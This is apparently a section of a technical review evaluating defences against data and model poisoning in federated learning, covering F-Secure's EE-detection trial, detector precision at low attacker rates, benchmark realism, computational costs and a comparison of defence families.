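### A test on real computers

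The security company F-Secure tested defences on data that hadn't been divided up artificially. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, studied a detector that learns which programs normally start which other programs. Each computer counts its own program launches, and the server adds up the counts. The detector then treats rare combinations as suspicious.

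An attacker can try to make a malicious combination look common by reporting many launches of it, or by reporting many other rare combinations so that the malicious one no longer stands out. Marchal and colleagues simulated both attacks on real reports from 3,149 computers, with five malicious combinations as targets.

The median protected all five targets when one attacker inflated the count, but none when ten did. Ten attackers are only 0.3% of the computers, but at most five honest computers had reported any given target, so the attackers were the majority among those that reported it. An honest majority overall doesn't protect the median when only a few computers have data on a target.

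Marchal and colleagues' own method, EE-detection, filters out unusual reports before the server adds them up. It describes each report with 18 numbers for how much of the computer's activity falls into each category of rarity. It learns the normal range of these numbers from earlier reports it treats as honest, and discards reports outside that range.

With 1,000 of the 3,149 reports poisoned, EE-detection found all 1,000 in every test. Auror, using the same 18 numbers, found between 66% and 100% of them, depending on the attack and the target. When attackers spread one attack thinly over 50 computers, EE-detection found 49 or 50 of the computers, and Auror found between 7 and 47.

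This comparison favours EE-detection in three ways. Marchal and colleagues chose the 18 numbers after studying the same two attacks. The attackers calculated how many false launches they would need to beat each aggregation rule, but they didn't try to keep their 18 numbers within the normal range. EE-detection also used a looser setting for one attack than for the other, and an operator wouldn't know which attack to prepare for.

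### When attackers are rare

A detector's precision falls as attackers become rarer, and its accuracy can hide this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 devices are malicious, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On average it flags 47.5 malicious devices and 47.5 honest ones, so half of the devices it flags are honest. Its accuracy is still about 95%, the same as that of a detector that never flags any device.

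The table shows how the same detector performs with other numbers of attackers.

| Malicious devices out of 1,000 | Malicious flagged | Honest flagged | Precision | Accuracy of this detector | Accuracy of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% | 95% | 80% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% | 95% | 99% |
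| 1 | 0.95 | 50 | 2% | 95% | 99.9% |

To reach 90% precision, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.6% with 50 attackers and about 0.1% with ten. An experiment in which a third of the contributors are malicious can therefore make a detector look far more precise than it would be in use.

The F-Secure results show this effect. With 1,000 poisoned reports, EE-detection's precision against inflated counts was 85% to 87%. At what appears to be the same setting, it flagged 241 of the 3,149 reports with no attack. Its precision with 50 attackers would therefore have been roughly 17%, even though it found nearly all of them. Auror's precision was between 62% and 72% with 1,000 poisoned reports. With 50, it wrongly flagged more than 500 honest computers, so its precision was below 9% even for the target on which it found 47 attackers.

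A stricter setting reduces false alarms. Marchal and colleagues ran EE-detection with such a setting for three months on more than 40,000 reports a day. It flagged between 0.05% and 0.2% of them, or about 20 to 80 reports a day. They had no reason to expect attacks during this time, so these were probably all false alarms.

Checking devices repeatedly can help if the detector's mistakes are random. Suppose the detector in the table checks each device 20 times and the operator excludes any device it flags at least five times. An honest device has only a 0.3% chance of being excluded. With 50 attackers among the 1,000 devices, precision rises from 50% to about 95%.

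In practice, a detector may flag the same honest devices repeatedly. During the F-Secure trial, EE-detection flagged reports from some tens of computers between 10 and 45 times each. Marchal and colleagues looked at 20 of the regularly flagged computers and found something unusual about all but one. Five were servers running maintenance tasks, four ran rare but harmless software, six had new installations or updates, two were undergoing security tests, one was malfunctioning, and one belonged to someone doing unusual work such as analysing malware. The detector was good at finding unusual computers, which is a different task from finding attackers.

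### Finding attackers and preventing damage

A detector can find most attackers and still fail to protect the model. In the F-Secure system, one poisoned report was enough to make a malicious combination look common. Auror's detection rate of 87% for some targets therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can try different reports and send one that Auror misses.

False alarms may do little damage. With no attack under way, Auror discarded 568 of the 3,149 reports, or 18%. (Marchal and colleagues also give its false positive rate on a larger dataset as 0.3%, which is hard to reconcile with this count.) The affected combinations moved by an average of only 0.26 steps on the detector's ten-step rarity scale, compared with 0.14 steps for EE-detection. The median doesn't exclude any computer, but it moved them by 0.92 steps because it changes how the server combines all the reports.

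These averages could hide a larger effect on a small group, since the discarded reports came from unusual computers. Marchal and colleagues argue that excluding such computers can help here because it keeps the detector strict about rare behaviour. A hospital with rare patients, by contrast, would want their data included.

A defence can also prevent damage without detecting any attackers, as Shrestha and Joshi's trust weights did. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a defence has prevented damage. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of data poisoning on MNIST, plain averaging kept a mean accuracy of 89.6% while the attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time.

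Attack success rates also need to be compared with the rate when there is no attacker. Tian and colleagues had attackers relabel coats as shirts, and measured success as the share of coats that the model classified as shirts. This share was about 8.3% even without attackers, because coats and shirts look alike in small grey pictures. A defence that reduced it to 8.6% had therefore removed almost all of the attack's effect.

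### How realistic are the tests?

Both simulated benchmarks use large shares of attackers, up to 48% in Zhang and colleagues' and 40% in Tian and colleagues'. Such shares are plausible when a few organisations train a model together, but less so with a million phones, where even 10% would be 100,000 phones. Marchal and colleagues assume an attacker might control a few dozen computers, or about 0.1% of a system with 40,000, because breaking into computers or buying software licences costs money.

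Researchers disagree about which case matters more. Zhang and colleagues criticise Shejwalkar and colleagues' 2022 evaluation of attacks on production systems for considering only small numbers of malicious contributors, which leaves the effect of larger groups unclear. But a popular phone app may realistically have only a small number of malicious contributors, and detectors then have the precision problem described above.

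Easy datasets can produce misleading rankings. In Tian and colleagues' test with uneven data and eight attackers out of 20, the score version of DSPO was the best method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, at 83.6%. Plain averaging reached 81.0%, so there was little to gain. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, the score version fell to 16.2% under the same conditions, far below plain averaging.

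Artificial data splits also weaken the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested only one level of unevenness in how many examples of each class a device held. Real devices also differ in their inputs, for instance because their cameras vary in quality. In both simulated studies, every device took part in every round, so attackers could never make up a majority by chance, as they sometimes can when the server picks a few devices at random for each round.

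Attacks that ignore the defence are harder to correct for. An adaptive attacker knows or guesses which defence the server uses and looks for the most harmful contribution that defence will accept. A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks can't show how a defence would fare against such an attacker. For example, Roux and colleagues' defence did much worse against an attack they designed to evade it.

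Zhang and colleagues' list includes several attacks that try to evade detection, but they aren't tailored to each of the 17 defences. Their version of one advanced attack is designed to get past Krum. Another, which makes many small changes, lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%, while sending random noise lowered it to 50.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard formula made the changes too small for this dataset. A real attacker could adjust their size, so the defences' good results against this attack may be due more to its settings than to the defences' strength.

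The benchmark fixes some faults of older comparisons. It tests data poisoning and model poisoning together, repeats the tests under two training procedures, and comes with code that other researchers can extend. Conditions still differed between defences, since some needed a lower learning rate on uneven data. The published averages also don't show how much results varied between runs, so small gaps, such as the 0.3 points between DnC and FLAME on CIFAR-10, are little evidence that one defence is better.

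Alhawas and Rassam report in their 2026 survey that researchers still lack standard benchmarks for the security of federated learning on phones and sensors, and often assume unrealistic attackers.

### What the defences cost

Zhang and colleagues also timed the defences on handwritten digits with a small network. The table shows how long each took compared with plain averaging.

| Defence | Time, as a multiple of plain averaging |
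|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum, median, Bulyan | 15 to 53 |
| Auror | 194 |
| DnC | 735 |
| FoolsGold | 1,634 |
| DeepSight | 1,710,000 |

Averaging is very quick, so methods that take many times as long can still be fast. If averaging took a thousandth of a second, Krum would take at most about a twentieth of a second and DnC less than a second. DeepSight, which examines several patterns in each update and tests models on up to 20,000 random inputs, would take 28 minutes per round. Zhang and colleagues single out FLTrust and FLAME as both effective and relatively quick.

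The methods' workloads also grow at different rates as more devices join. The median's workload grows in proportion to the number of devices, but Krum, FLAME and DSPO compare every pair of devices, which means 1,225 pairs for 50 devices and about 50 million for 10,000.

Unlike comparing updates on the server, testing models on other devices requires extra communication. Tian and colleagues say that Zhao and colleagues' version of this testing doubles the amount of communication.

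The slowest attack in the benchmark took 97 times as long as normal training because it repeatedly searched for an update that Krum would accept. That could be an obstacle for an attacker using hijacked phones, but not for one running fake devices on a powerful computer.

### The main families side by side

The table sets out what each family of methods needs and produces, with the result that best supports it and its main weakness.

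| Family | What it needs | What it produces | Best-supported result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting between slices of data | Readable data, with most slices clean | Flagged samples | Cleaning raised one sensor's detection of attacks from 0% to 100% on three servers | Poison in most slices |
| Removal tests | Readable data and trusted reference data | Flagged groups of samples | Improved the model with seven of ten devices malicious | Reference data without the attacked cases |
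| Partition voting | Separate models and a limit on the amount of poison | Certificates | Half of CIFAR-10 test images certified against nine added or removed samples | Lower accuracy, and no attacker found |
| Comparing human labellers | Several labels per item and usually an honest majority | Weights or flagged workers | Removing up to ten workers raised accuracy by 9.8% on average on five real datasets | Attackers who are honest except on chosen items |
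| Peer labelling | Access to samples or shared public data, and accurate peers | Flagged samples or corrected labels | Accuracy on photographs with a trigger rose from 12.3% to 93.4% | Correctly labelled poison and shared mistakes |
| Peer verification | Labelled data on the validators, most of them honest | Accepted or rejected updates | CrowdGuard found all nine attackers among 20 devices | Attackers who control the committee |
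| Comparing updates with each other | Visible updates, usually an honest majority and similar data | Weights, flagged contributors or a robust average | Multi-Krum cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 57.9% to 8.6% | Uneven data |
| Comparing updates with a trusted one | Visible updates and a root dataset | Trust weights | FLTrust raised accuracy under model poisoning on MNIST from 62.4% to 92.0% | Gaps in the root dataset |

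Only the last two results come from the same benchmark, and they involve different attacks and datasets. Readers can use the first table in this section to rank Multi-Krum and FLTrust on each task. The other six results come from separate experiments with their own attackers, data and measures, so they can't be ranked against each other or against the last two. For example, CrowdGuard's perfect score doesn't show that it would beat Multi-Krum, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test CrowdGuard and Rieger and colleagues used different attacks.
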